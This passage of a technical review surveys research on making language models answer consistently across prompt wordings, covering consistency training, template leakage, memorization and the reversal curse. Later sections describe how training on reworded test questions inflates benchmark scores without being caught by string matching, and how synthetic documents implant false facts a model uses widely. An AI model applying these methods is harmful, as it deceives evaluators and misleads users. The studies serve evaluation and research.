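Kappa and accuracy moved in opposite directions on 5 of the 11 datasets, although some of these changes were small. The worst case was WSC, where kappa nearly doubled while accuracy fell by 10.9 points. When the researchers used correct answers instead of kappa to choose when to stop training, accuracy rose on all 11 datasets, including WSC. So training had produced a better model along the way, but using kappa to decide when to stop did not select it.

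Kappa doesn't detect errors when a model gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question but varies its answers across questions. For example, suppose a model answers "no" to every version of a question when the truth is "yes", and "yes" when the truth is "no". If the truth is "yes" for half the questions, the model's agreement is 1, Pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 1, but its accuracy is zero.

Kappa can also be low for an accurate model. If 95% of the correct answers are "yes", the model in the example above may be very accurate despite its kappa of 0.16. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues avoided kappa in a later study because of this known problem with uneven labels.

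### Newer models gain less from swarm distillation

That later study, *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025), repeated swarm distillation on the same 11 datasets with Qwen2.5 3B, a newer model. Average agreement fell by 0.38 points, and the average F1 score rose by only 1.40 points. F1 combines how many of a label's cases the model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label.

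Results on open-ended requests are also discouraging. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small benchmark and checked them by hand. They scored each reply by the estimated chance that a GPT-4 judge would prefer it to GPT-4's own reply. Llama 2 70B scored 32.2% on the original requests, 54.9% with the best wording of each request and 9.4% with the worst. Some of this range must be due to chance, because the best and worst of eleven noisy scores will differ even if the wording has no effect.

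Cao and colleagues found that existing methods for improving consistency did little to raise the worst scores. Hejabi and colleagues reported that swarm distillation made the models they tested more consistent but lowered their overall performance. They suspect this happens because averaging gives a prompt wording that works badly as much weight as one that works well.

### Training on the majority answer

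Hejabi and colleagues therefore replaced the average with a vote. Their method, Flip-Flop Consistency, works as follows for each unlabeled question.

1. The model answers the question in every template.
2. If no answer wins more than half of the templates, training skips the question.
3. Otherwise, the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training raises its probability in every template.
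4. The method picks out the few templates in which the majority answer has the largest lead. Training then moves the other templates toward the average probabilities of this confident group, and pulls more strongly the further behind they are.
5. If every template already gives the same answer with a large lead, training skips step 4 and only draws their probabilities slightly closer together.

Suppose five templates give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and B gets the remaining probability. Swarm distillation would pull all five toward their average of 0.58, which leaves the model with only a slight preference for A. Flip-Flop Consistency uses A as the pseudo-label because three of the five templates favor it, and pushes A's probability toward 1 in every template. If the confident group has two members, the other three templates also move toward that group's average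 of 0.85. This works much better than swarm distillation if A is right, but if A is wrong, it trains the model to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

On Qwen2.5 3B, agreement rose by an average of 11.62 points over the 11 datasets and F1 by 8.94 points. On Llama 3.2 3B, the increases were 14.21 and 7.98 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the vote. When the group used only steps 1 to 3 on Qwen, agreement rose by 11.68 points and F1 by 8.36, so aligning the probabilities added about half a point of F1 and did not increase agreement.

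The method computes its loss without labeled answers, but the researchers used them to set the training parameters for each dataset and to select the version of the model with the highest F1. A developer without labels could not do this and would probably see smaller gains. The WSC result of Zhou and colleagues shows how much the choice of stopping point can matter.

The researchers also tested for collapse in the model's internal representations. On the four datasets where this test is easiest to interpret, examples with the same correct label moved closer together, while the distance between labels stayed the same or grew. Collapse would probably have shrunk that distance.

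### Results on templates and datasets outside the training

Some of the improvement carried over to templates the model had not seen in training. Hejabi and colleagues held out five templates on each of four datasets and trained on five of the others, or on ten where there were enough. Agreement and F1 on the held-out templates generally rose with the number of training templates, although results on ANLI R3 got slightly worse with ten. They report further gains from training on every template, but those aren't evidence of transfer because the training then included the test templates.

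The model also improved on tasks it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained it on one dataset at a time and tested it on the ten others. They didn't train on CB, WSC or WiC because the method had already worked poorly on them, which left 80 pairs of training and test datasets. F1 rose in 74 of the pairs and agreement in 64. Training on 300 COPA questions raised F1 on the other datasets by an average of 11.8 points. The model can't have learned the answers to those datasets from COPA, so it probably learned something more general, such as how to respond to prompts written in this style.

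### When the majority answer helps

For a question with two possible answers, let θ again be the share of versions that the model gets right. If training makes the model give its majority answer to every version, θ becomes 1 wherever it was above one half and 0 wherever it was below. Accuracy rises by 0.2 on a question with θ = 0.8 and falls by 0.2 on one with θ = 0.2. Questions that the model gets right or wrong in every version don't change. Training on the majority answer therefore improves accuracy only if the gains outweigh the losses.

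For example, suppose that a model answers 1,000 such questions, each in five versions.

| Questions | Versions answered correctly | Expected right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5 of 5 | 600 | 600 |
| 200 | 4 of 5 | 160 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 of 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | | 780 | 800 |

Accuracy rises from 78% to 80%. If the first group had 400 questions and the other three had 200 each, accuracy would be 60% both before and after training, but the flip rate would still drop from 40% to zero.

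Hejabi and colleagues checked how good the majority answers of the untrained Qwen model were. The table compares this with what training achieved. (They measured the majority answers and the final results on different questions from the same datasets.)

| Dataset | F1 of majority answers | F1 before training | F1 after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 92.8 | 81.7 | 90.8 | 81.5% | 90.7% |
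| StoryCloze | 89.2 | 85.4 | 96.3 | 85.2% | 97.3% |
| RTE | 83.1 | 77.9 | 81.6 | 85.1% | 93.4% |
| ANLI R1 | 66.9 | 39.2 | 58.4 | 52.3% | 78.9% |
| WSC | 38.7 | 42.4 | 41.7 | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 35.4 | 70.3 | 50.9% | 77.0% |
| CB | 35.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 46.7% | 50.3% |
| WiC | 1.2 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 85.0% | 87.0% |

Training helped on the datasets where the majority answers were good. On WSC, CB and WiC, where they were poor, agreement still rose by 1 to 4 points, but F1 fell or hardly changed. On WiC, Llama 3.2 3B's agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

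The WiC row also shows that agreement can be a poor guide to whether the majority answer is right. More than half of the templates gave the same answer on 99.6% of the WiC questions, so the majority looked very reliable. But an F1 of 1.2 probably means that the majority answer was "different meaning" for nearly every pair of sentences, and that the model had almost collapsed on this task before any consistency training.

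HellaSwag doesn't fit the pattern. Its majority answers had an F1 of only 37.8, but training raised the model's F1 from 35.4 to 70.3. A model that copied its majority answers would have stayed near 38. Hejabi and colleagues don't explain the jump. The wrong pseudo-labels may have been scattered across the three wrong options, leaving the right answer as the only consistent pattern for the model to learn. Using labeled questions to decide when to stop training may also have helped. Good majority answers are therefore a reasonable sign that this kind of training will work, but it can still work when they are poor.

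### Fewer errors, but fewer warnings

Even when consistency training improves accuracy, it can make the remaining errors harder to find. In the invented example above, the model initially gave 220 wrong answers, 120 of them on questions where its answer changed between versions. After training, it gave 200 wrong answers and none of them changed between versions, so a tester could no longer find errors by rewording the questions.

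The results on the X-ray model are consistent with this. Before training with both loss terms, it got 25 of the 158 questions wrong and flipped on 23, so rewording could have exposed up to 23 of the 25 errors. After training, it got 28 wrong and flipped on 7, so rewording could have exposed at most 7. These are upper limits because a model can also flip on questions it got right in the original wording.

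The effect was stronger for Llama 3.2 3B on WinoGrande, a test in which the model fills a blank with one of two nouns. Flip-Flop Consistency raised its F1 from 52.2 to 66.8 and its agreement from 80.9% to 98.9%. With five templates and two possible answers, a question whose answer changes between templates has an agreement score of 40% to 60%, instead of 100%. At least 32% of the questions therefore changed answers before training, and at most 2.7% did afterwards. On a test like this, an F1 of 66.8 means the model still gets about a third of the questions wrong, so a changed answer can now reveal at most about one error in twelve. Hejabi and colleagues did not test how well the trained models' confidence matches their accuracy, or whether the models can tell when to withhold an answer.

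## Does stability learned from templates carry over to new wordings?

A model that learns to answer consistently in a few templates usually keeps some of that consistency in new wordings, but the amount varies widely. Measured losses from an unfamiliar wording range from nothing detectable to almost half of a model's successes. High agreement on the training templates is compatible with either result, so a tester has to try wordings that were left out of training. Hejabi and colleagues tested Flip-Flop Consistency this way and found gains, but only on a small scale.

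### How developers make templated data

Templates turn a small set of questions into a very large one. *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Linjordet and Balog, 2020) describes this process for DBNQA, a dataset for systems that answer questions from a database.

1. Start with a question that someone has already written, such as "Is Peter Piper Pizza in the pizza industry?"
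2. Replace the names with slots, which gives "Is B in the A industry?"
3. Fill the slots with other names from the database, which gives "Is tiger aircraft in the aerospace industry?" and many similar questions.

The 894,499 questions in DBNQA come from templates based on two sets that total about 5,500 questions. Each question comes with a formal query that fetches its answer from the database. Developers without such a database often have a language model write the answers, and these pseudo-labels contain any mistakes the model makes.

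A model trained on this data may learn what the question means, in which case it can also handle "Does tiger aircraft work in aerospace?" Or it may learn only that prompts of the form "Is ... in the ... industry?" call for a certain kind of query, in which case it may fail on the new wording. It gets the filled-in copies right in both cases, so adding more names to the same template doesn't show which it has learned.

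### Splitting by template instead of by item

To tell the two apart, a tester has to split the data by template rather than by item. Suppose a developer writes ten templates for asking about capitals and fills each with 100 countries, producing 1,000 prompts. The usual procedure holds out a random 20% of the prompts for testing. A template would be missing from the training data only if all 100 of its prompts landed in the test set. The probability of that is 0.2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Every test prompt therefore uses a template from training, a problem called template leakage, and a model that had learned only the ten patterns would pass. A template split would instead train on eight templates and test on the other two.

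The same mistake can hide instability. Suppose that after consistency training, the model gives each country the same answer in all eight training templates, but a ninth template changes the answer for 30 of the 100 countries. The flip rate is 0% over the training templates and 30% over all nine.

A tester can also hold out the names, the wording or both, and a good score means something different in each case.

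| Test prompts | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Trained wording, new country | The model can apply a trained pattern to new names |
| New wording, trained country | The model's answer doesn't depend on the trained wording |
| New wording, new country | The model can handle both changes at once |

None of these tests rules out memorized content, which can survive rewording.

### Losses on unseen templates

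Linjordet and Balog checked how much template leakage had inflated earlier results on DBNQA. They trained three small recurrent neural networks to translate English questions into SPARQL, a database query language. Recurrent networks are an older design than the transformers behind current language models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures its overlap with the reference query on a scale from 0 to 100.

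| Network | Random item split | Template split, seen templates | Template split, unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 62.5 | 65.0 | 41.1 |
| With attention, version 1 | 79.2 | 85.1 | 54.4 |
| With attention, version 2 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 54.6 |

(Attention lets a network draw on individual words of the question as it writes the query.) In the middle column, which serves as a control, the networks trained under the template split did as well as the others on new questions from familiar templates, so the drop of 24 to 31 points on unseen templates did not come from poorer training overall.

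The BLEU scores on unseen templates are still well above zero, but it is hard to tell from them how often a user would get the right answer. A query that names the wrong relation can share most of its text with the correct query and still return a wrong answer. BLEU could therefore overstate how well the networks answer questions on unseen templates.

More training data helped somewhat. Linjordet and Balog trained on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, and the two networks with attention improved steadily on both seen and unseen templates. Moving half of the held-out seed questions into training had a less clear effect. BLEU on unseen templates rose by 1.5 and 2.4 points for two of the networks and fell by 1.3 for the third. The move also halved the test set, so the scores before and after it come from different questions.

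### New phrasings of an instruction

Instruction tuning is a larger version of the same practice. Developers train a model on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction in several templates, so that it will follow instructions it has not seen. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested how well this works. They recruited 36 graduate students in language processing, who wrote 319 new instructions for tasks from two large benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-bench. They compared accuracy on these instructions with accuracy on phrasings from the models' training data.

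| Model | Seen phrasings | Unseen phrasings | Loss in points | Largest loss on one type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 | 14.0 |

The average loss is 3.8 points in the table but over five in the paper's text. For the larger Flan-T5, the introduction gives a loss of 6.9 points, while the detailed results give 2.2. The smaller figures are safer to use. Even these may overstate the effect of novelty, because the seen instructions fit any task of a given type, while most of the new ones were written for a single task. Some of the loss could also come from how well the students wrote the new instructions.

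A second experiment makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Sun and colleagues gave the larger Flan-T5 instructions from its training data that belonged to an unrelated task but asked for the same kind of output. On average over seven BIG-bench datasets, the model did better with these wrong but familiar instructions than with correct but unfamiliar ones. Plausibly, the text of each example already shows what the task is, and the familiar instruction mainly prompts the model to answer in the right form. If so, part of the skill the model gained in training depends on the pattern of the instruction and not on its meaning. The gap between seen and unseen phrasings did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

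### Does a model's own data strengthen its shortcuts?

Data that a model writes itself raises a further worry. If the model already relies on a shortcut, its data may contain the shortcut more often than human data does, and training on that data could then strengthen it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this directly in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*

Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. This works for "The judge praised the tall lawyer" and "The judge praised the lawyer", but fails for "The judge was praised by the lawyer" and "The judge praised the lawyer". Zhang and Pavlick measured ordinary performance on MultiNLI, a general benchmark for the task, and reliance on shortcuts on HANS, a benchmark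 of cases designed to mislead models that use shortcuts.

They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to do the task and another to write examples of it when given a label. The second copy wrote about 1.8 million examples. They then trained the first copy further on samples of 18,020 to 73,080 of these, or on the same number of human-written examples. They repeated this with six starting models, which had already been trained on between zero and 391,722 human-written examples.

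If the worry were right, MultiNLI scores would rise while HANS scores fell. This happened clearly for only one of the six starting models, the one trained on 20,000 examples. The most thoroughly trained model also lost a fair amount on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, however, human data raised HANS scores more than synthetic data did, or lowered them less.

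The composition of the data helps explain why the effect was weak. All the words of the second sentence appeared in the first in 3.9% of the synthetic "follows" examples and 1.6% of the human ones, but this complete overlap was also more common under the other two labels in the synthetic data. As a result, overlap predicted "follows" hardly better in the synthetic data than in the human data. The label was correct for about 92% of the overlapping examples in the synthetic data and 90% in the human data. When Zhang and Pavlick built a synthetic set in which complete overlap always meant "follows", accuracy on examples where it doesn't dropped toward zero.

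This gives some reassurance about ordinary synthetic data, but the experiment used only one task and one old model, and it tested a shortcut within the question rather than sensitivity to rewording. The generator also wrote each example to match a given label, whereas pseudo-labels are assigned to existing examples.

### Training on paraphrases

Training on many wordings with correct answers is an obvious remedy for dependence on a few patterns. Choi (2025) did this in *RoParQ*, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question. Choi then trained three small models to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was right for both before answering.

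To compute his consistency score, he takes the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averages it over questions, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm. A rise of 1 therefore means that the average standard deviation has halved. The table converts the scores back to percentage points, where lower values mean steadier accuracy.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Variation before | Variation after |
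|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The models became more consistent in five of the six cases and more accurate in five, with both improving in four. Llama's mathematics answers became more consistent but less accurate, so the consistency score alone would be misleading.

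Llama's stability gains are the largest in the table, but they are probably inflated. The benchmark includes only questions that the original Llama 3.1 8B reliably got right in just one or two of three wordings, and almost any change to the model would make it look more stable on questions chosen for its inconsistency. The test questions also came from the same benchmark as the training questions, and the same two models paraphrased both. The results therefore show that the training works on new questions, but they don't test whether it works on a new style of paraphrase.

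### New facts or steadier recall?

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of transfer in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small model to write paraphrases that kept a question's meaning but caused another model to answer wrongly. They then trained Qwen3 8B on such paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, using the dataset's correct answers as labels. For the test, they had four different models write eight paraphrases of each question and kept those that a judge model considered equivalent. They also tested on PopQA, a factual dataset not used in training. The table shows results for two of the four paraphrasers.

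| Test set and paraphraser | Average accuracy | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, Hallucination-R1 | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| PopQA, Hallucination-R1 | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% → 17.9% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

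The gains carried over to paraphrasers that were not used to generate the training data, and smaller gains appeared on a second dataset. The other two paraphrasers showed the same pattern.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the model mostly became steadier on questions it could already answer, and the results fit this well. In the first row, the model initially answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in at least one wording, but only about one in six of those in every wording. After training, it answered nearly half of them correctly in every wording. The share it could answer in at least one wording fell slightly, which would be odd if training had taught it many new facts.

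The totals aren't enough to answer this question, because a model may have learned some facts and lost others. The any-version score can also fall even if the model loses no knowledge, because a more consistent model makes fewer lucky guesses. On PopQA, the group counted an answer only if it matched the key exactly, so learning to give short answers in the expected form may explain part of that gain.

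The first row also shows a drawback for anyone who uses changed answers as a warning of errors. The share of questions that the model got right in some wordings and wrong in others fell from 32.3% to 18.5%, while the share it got wrong in every wording rose from 61.7% to 64.6%. Some of those wrong answers probably still change with the wording, but the paper doesn't report how many.

### Does a consistency loss add anything?

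Training on paraphrases with correct labels already pushes a model toward giving the same answer to all of them. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explicit consistency loss adds anything in robot control. The main model it tests, OpenVLA, is a language model adapted to turn a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. For each group of tasks in the study's simulated benchmark, OpenVLA had trained on ten instructions, one fixed sentence per task, which is about as narrow as templated training can be.

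Li and colleagues compared the unmodified system with three versions trained further on the same demonstrations. The first used only the original instructions, as a control for the extra training. The second used 210 paraphrases of those instructions. The third used originals and paraphrases in equal parts, with an added loss that penalized differences between the movements it predicted for the two. The table gives success rates over 250 trials on one group of tasks.

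| Version | Original instruction | Paraphrases from the training pool | Paraphrases held out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| More training on original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Training on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Originals, paraphrases and consistency loss | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Before paraphrase training, rewording the instruction lowered the system's score by 38 points. Training on paraphrases removed almost all of this drop, even for held-out phrasings in a more conversational style. The drop remained in the control, which had extra training without the new wordings, so the improvement came from the wordings rather than the extra training. Adding a consistency loss had no measurable effect. The system's predictions for an instruction and its paraphrase were very far apart before training and nearly the same by the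 end, but training on paraphrases alone was already bringing them together.

A robot could also become insensitive to wording by ignoring the instruction and acting on the scene alone. To check for this, the researchers gave the system the instruction for a different task and counted how often it still completed the original one. The rate was 2.4% before training, 2.8% after training on paraphrases and 4.8% with the consistency loss, so the system still depended on the instruction. Few studies of text-only models include a similar check.

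The demonstrations supplied correct movements for every paraphrase, so the result is weak evidence about consistency training without labels, where a consistency loss may be the only signal. A language model pretrained on varied text should also gain less from training on paraphrases than a robot system limited to ten sentences.

### What predicts transfer

The number of training templates is the most dependable predictor of whether stability carries over to new wordings. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) varied the number of templates per dataset and found that both average and worst-template performance rose with it. The one exception was a small Llama model that did better with two templates than with three. Developers also can't easily pick one good template in advance, because the best single template for one model was the best for another on only about 30% of datasets. Choosing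 templates at random gave the most stable results. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) drew random prompts from a large synthetic set throughout training and reported that the resulting models were robust to unseen prompts.

Training on a single template is sometimes enough, though. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), small models trained with one prompt to classify film reviews as positive or negative stayed accurate on two other prompts. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for 12 models trained on a single template to draw random numbers from a stated distribution. Every model did better on the worst of four prompt versions after training than on the best version before training. The smallest models struggled most when the prompt gave the numbers in JSON, a structured data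 format. Wording may have mattered less in these two tasks because the content of the prompt leaves little doubt about what to do.

How far the new wording is from the old also matters. Sun and colleagues found that the students' instructions for MMLU were closer to the training instructions, in the model's internal representation, than those for BIG-bench, and the models lost at most 2.2 points on MMLU. Before it was trained on paraphrases, the robot system lost 14.8 points when words were replaced with synonyms, 28.8 with typing errors and changed capitals, and 48.0 when the sentence was completely restructured. After that training, only typing errors, which the training had not included, still caused a noticeable drop, of 6.8 points, and even that could be chance. *The Price of Format* (2025) similarly found that the quality of a model's replies depended mainly on whether the format in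 use matched the format in training.

Distance is hard to measure in advance, however. On a standard measure of sentence similarity, the held-out robot instructions were further from the originals than the restructured ones were, yet the untouched system's performance fell by 28 points on the held-out instructions and 48 on the restructured ones. Testers who want to know how a model will handle users' phrasings are better off collecting examples of them than estimating their distance.

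Stability that carries over to new wordings is useful only if the training labels are correct. If the majority answer used as a pseudo-label is wrong, training on varied templates will probably spread the error to held-out wordings too. The strongest transfer results, from the factual questions and the robot, both come from training with correct labels, but none of these studies compared correct and incorrect labels on held-out wordings.

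## Can a memorized answer pass a rewording test?

A memorized answer can pass a rewording test if the model has linked it to the question's meaning rather than its exact wording. Suppose a model's training data contains the false statement that the Berlin Wall fell in 1987 (it fell in 1989). The model can store this date in three forms.

| What the model has stored | What it can do with the false date |
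|---|---|
| Memorized string | Complete the training sentence "The Berlin Wall fell in" with 1987, but not answer a question in other words |
| Memorized answer | Reply "1987" to any question about when the Wall fell, but not draw conclusions from the date |
| Usable fact | Also work out that the Wall, which went up in 1961, stood for 26 years |

Rewording the question exposes a memorized string because the model's answer changes. With either a memorized answer or a usable fact, the model gives 1987 in every wording, so a tester who only rewords the question can't tell the two apart.

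### Facts locked inside a sentence

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorize many facts as strings of text and still be unable to answer questions about them. They invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography for each, covering birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies, and the models memorized them.

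Next, the researchers trained the models on roughly 300,000 questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. When the original text had contained only one biography per person, accuracy on the other half was close to zero. Larger models, longer training and different settings didn't help. The training included many questions in this form, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the failure.

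Accuracy rose sharply when the original text stated the facts in varied ways. The researchers generated several biographies per person from different templates, replaced "she" with the full name, or shuffled the sentences. Varying only some people's biographies also raised accuracy on people whose biographies stayed the same.

To find out why, the researchers trained probes, simple programs that try to read a fact from a model's internal state. With varied biographies, a probe could read most facts as soon as the model had processed the person's name. With a single biography, the information was spread over the whole text. Plausibly, the sentences before the employer already identify the person, so the model can predict the employer without linking it to the name. A question that contains only the name then gives the model too little information to recall the employer.

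Mixing questions into the training text from the start also worked. Even with a single biography per person, models trained this way correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people whose questions had not been in the training data. They answered 77.7% correctly when a language model had written the biographies in a more natural style. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, another group later confirmed their findings on a pretrained Llama model, and their own follow-up with 20 million people gave similar results.

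Training on a single template therefore tends to make a model memorize strings, and varied restatements help it answer questions about their content. This is useful if the statements are true. But the method worked on invented biographies, so varied restatements should make a wrong pseudo-label just as easy to retrieve as a correct one.

### Training on the test in other words

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained models on reworded questions from three benchmarks, then tested them on the originals. A strong language model reworded each question, and did so again if a string-matching program could still match it to the original. The table gives accuracy on the original questions. For MMLU, the training data reworded both the questions and the answer options.

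| Model | Benchmark | Before | After training on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3% | 82.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K (mathematics) | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, so on paper the larger CodeLlama had overtaken a far stronger model. The gains are almost certainly memorized answers to the test questions, although scores on fresh problems would have settled the matter. (The MMLU comparison is slightly uneven, because the original models saw five worked examples before each question and the trained models saw none.)

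The answers even carried over between languages. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions, with the options left in English, raised the smaller Llama's score on the English test to 91.1%. When the options were also in Chinese, the score was 74.3%. The 17-point gap suggests that only part of what the model learned depended on the exact text of the options.

This can happen by accident. CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 generated, contained rewordings of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems. A developer who trains on model-generated data could therefore be training on test questions, and neither string matching nor a rewording test would reveal it.

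### Facts that work in one direction

Paraphrase training can also produce answers that hold up under rewording but fail when the question is reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on 30 invented facts of each type, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. The table shows accuracy on held-out prompts.

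| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A rewording test would have shown that the model knew the description-first facts very well, but it got almost none of them right when the question gave the name and asked for the description. When given the description from a name-first fact, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts stated in both orders did not help.

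The usual way of training language models gives a likely explanation. For a sentence with a name n followed by a description d, training minimizes

−ln p(n) − ln p(d | n).

Training on "A is B", where A is a name and B a description, teaches the model to predict the description from the name. The reverse question requires p(n | d), the probability of the name given the description, which does not appear in the training objective. The model has trouble retrieving the fact from its parameters rather than with the logic, since it can easily work out "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt.

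The same pattern seems to affect real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but the child of a given parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Allen-Zhu and Li's later paper on knowledge manipulation, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), found that models retrieve stored facts well but struggle to use them, even for simple classifications such as whether an attribute is odd or even. The models' accuracy at finding the person who fits a given attribute was close to 0% whatever the prompt.

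Other training methods reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed questions for GLM, which is trained partly to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues improved results by also training on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

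It is less clear that such methods give a model one fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models answer reversed questions correctly only if training explicitly makes them predict the first item from the second. The models' internal representations looked more like two separate entries than one shared fact. A model trained on both directions may therefore have memorized two answers, in which case answering a reversed question correctly would be little evidence that it can use the fact elsewhere.

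### False facts that a model can use

Training can go further and implant a false fact that a model applies in new situations. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with synthetic document finetuning, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. For each false fact, a language model described in detail a world in which the fact was true, then wrote about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained the model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

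Researchers tested 24 false facts, including the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each reply matched the false fact or the true one.

| Test | Example or method | Result for most facts |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | The model used the false fact |
| Implied question | Ask about heat safety in commercial bakeries | The reply fitted the false fact |
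| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens | The reply fitted the false fact |
| Self-scrutiny | Tell the model that its training contained something false | Only slightly weaker belief |
| Debate | Have a second model argue against the fact for four turns | The model usually kept to it |

The researchers discarded replies that the judge found ambiguous, so the results leave out cases where the model hedged. Two other methods did worse. Telling the model the false fact in its prompt worked until someone challenged it, and editing the parameters directly did not produce a fact the model could use widely.

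The experiment most relevant to paraphrase training kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how much they differed from one another. In the least varied version, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. This was enough for a memorized answer, and it worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the fact directly. It worked much worse on the tests of wider use.

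False facts were harder to implant through training when they clashed with basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. The best predictor of whether a fact could be implanted was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before this training, which explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. In Qwen3 32B with six implanted facts, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning before the answer barely reduced the false replies.

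A model with an implanted fact may not believe it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the model may be playing a role, or may hold the fact only in some contexts. The researchers' own probes partly support this caution. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted facts as true, but a stricter probe could distinguish all but the most plausible ones from real knowledge.

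In a follow-up, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make one model accept any false fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, each document starting with a statement of its fact. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the model treated the fact as its own knowledge in 9% of replies before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. These facts held up less well when a user pushed back than facts implanted one at a time. Rewarding the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt raised the scores further, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the model was trained on the measure meant to test it.

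### Does a lower score on paraphrases show memorization?

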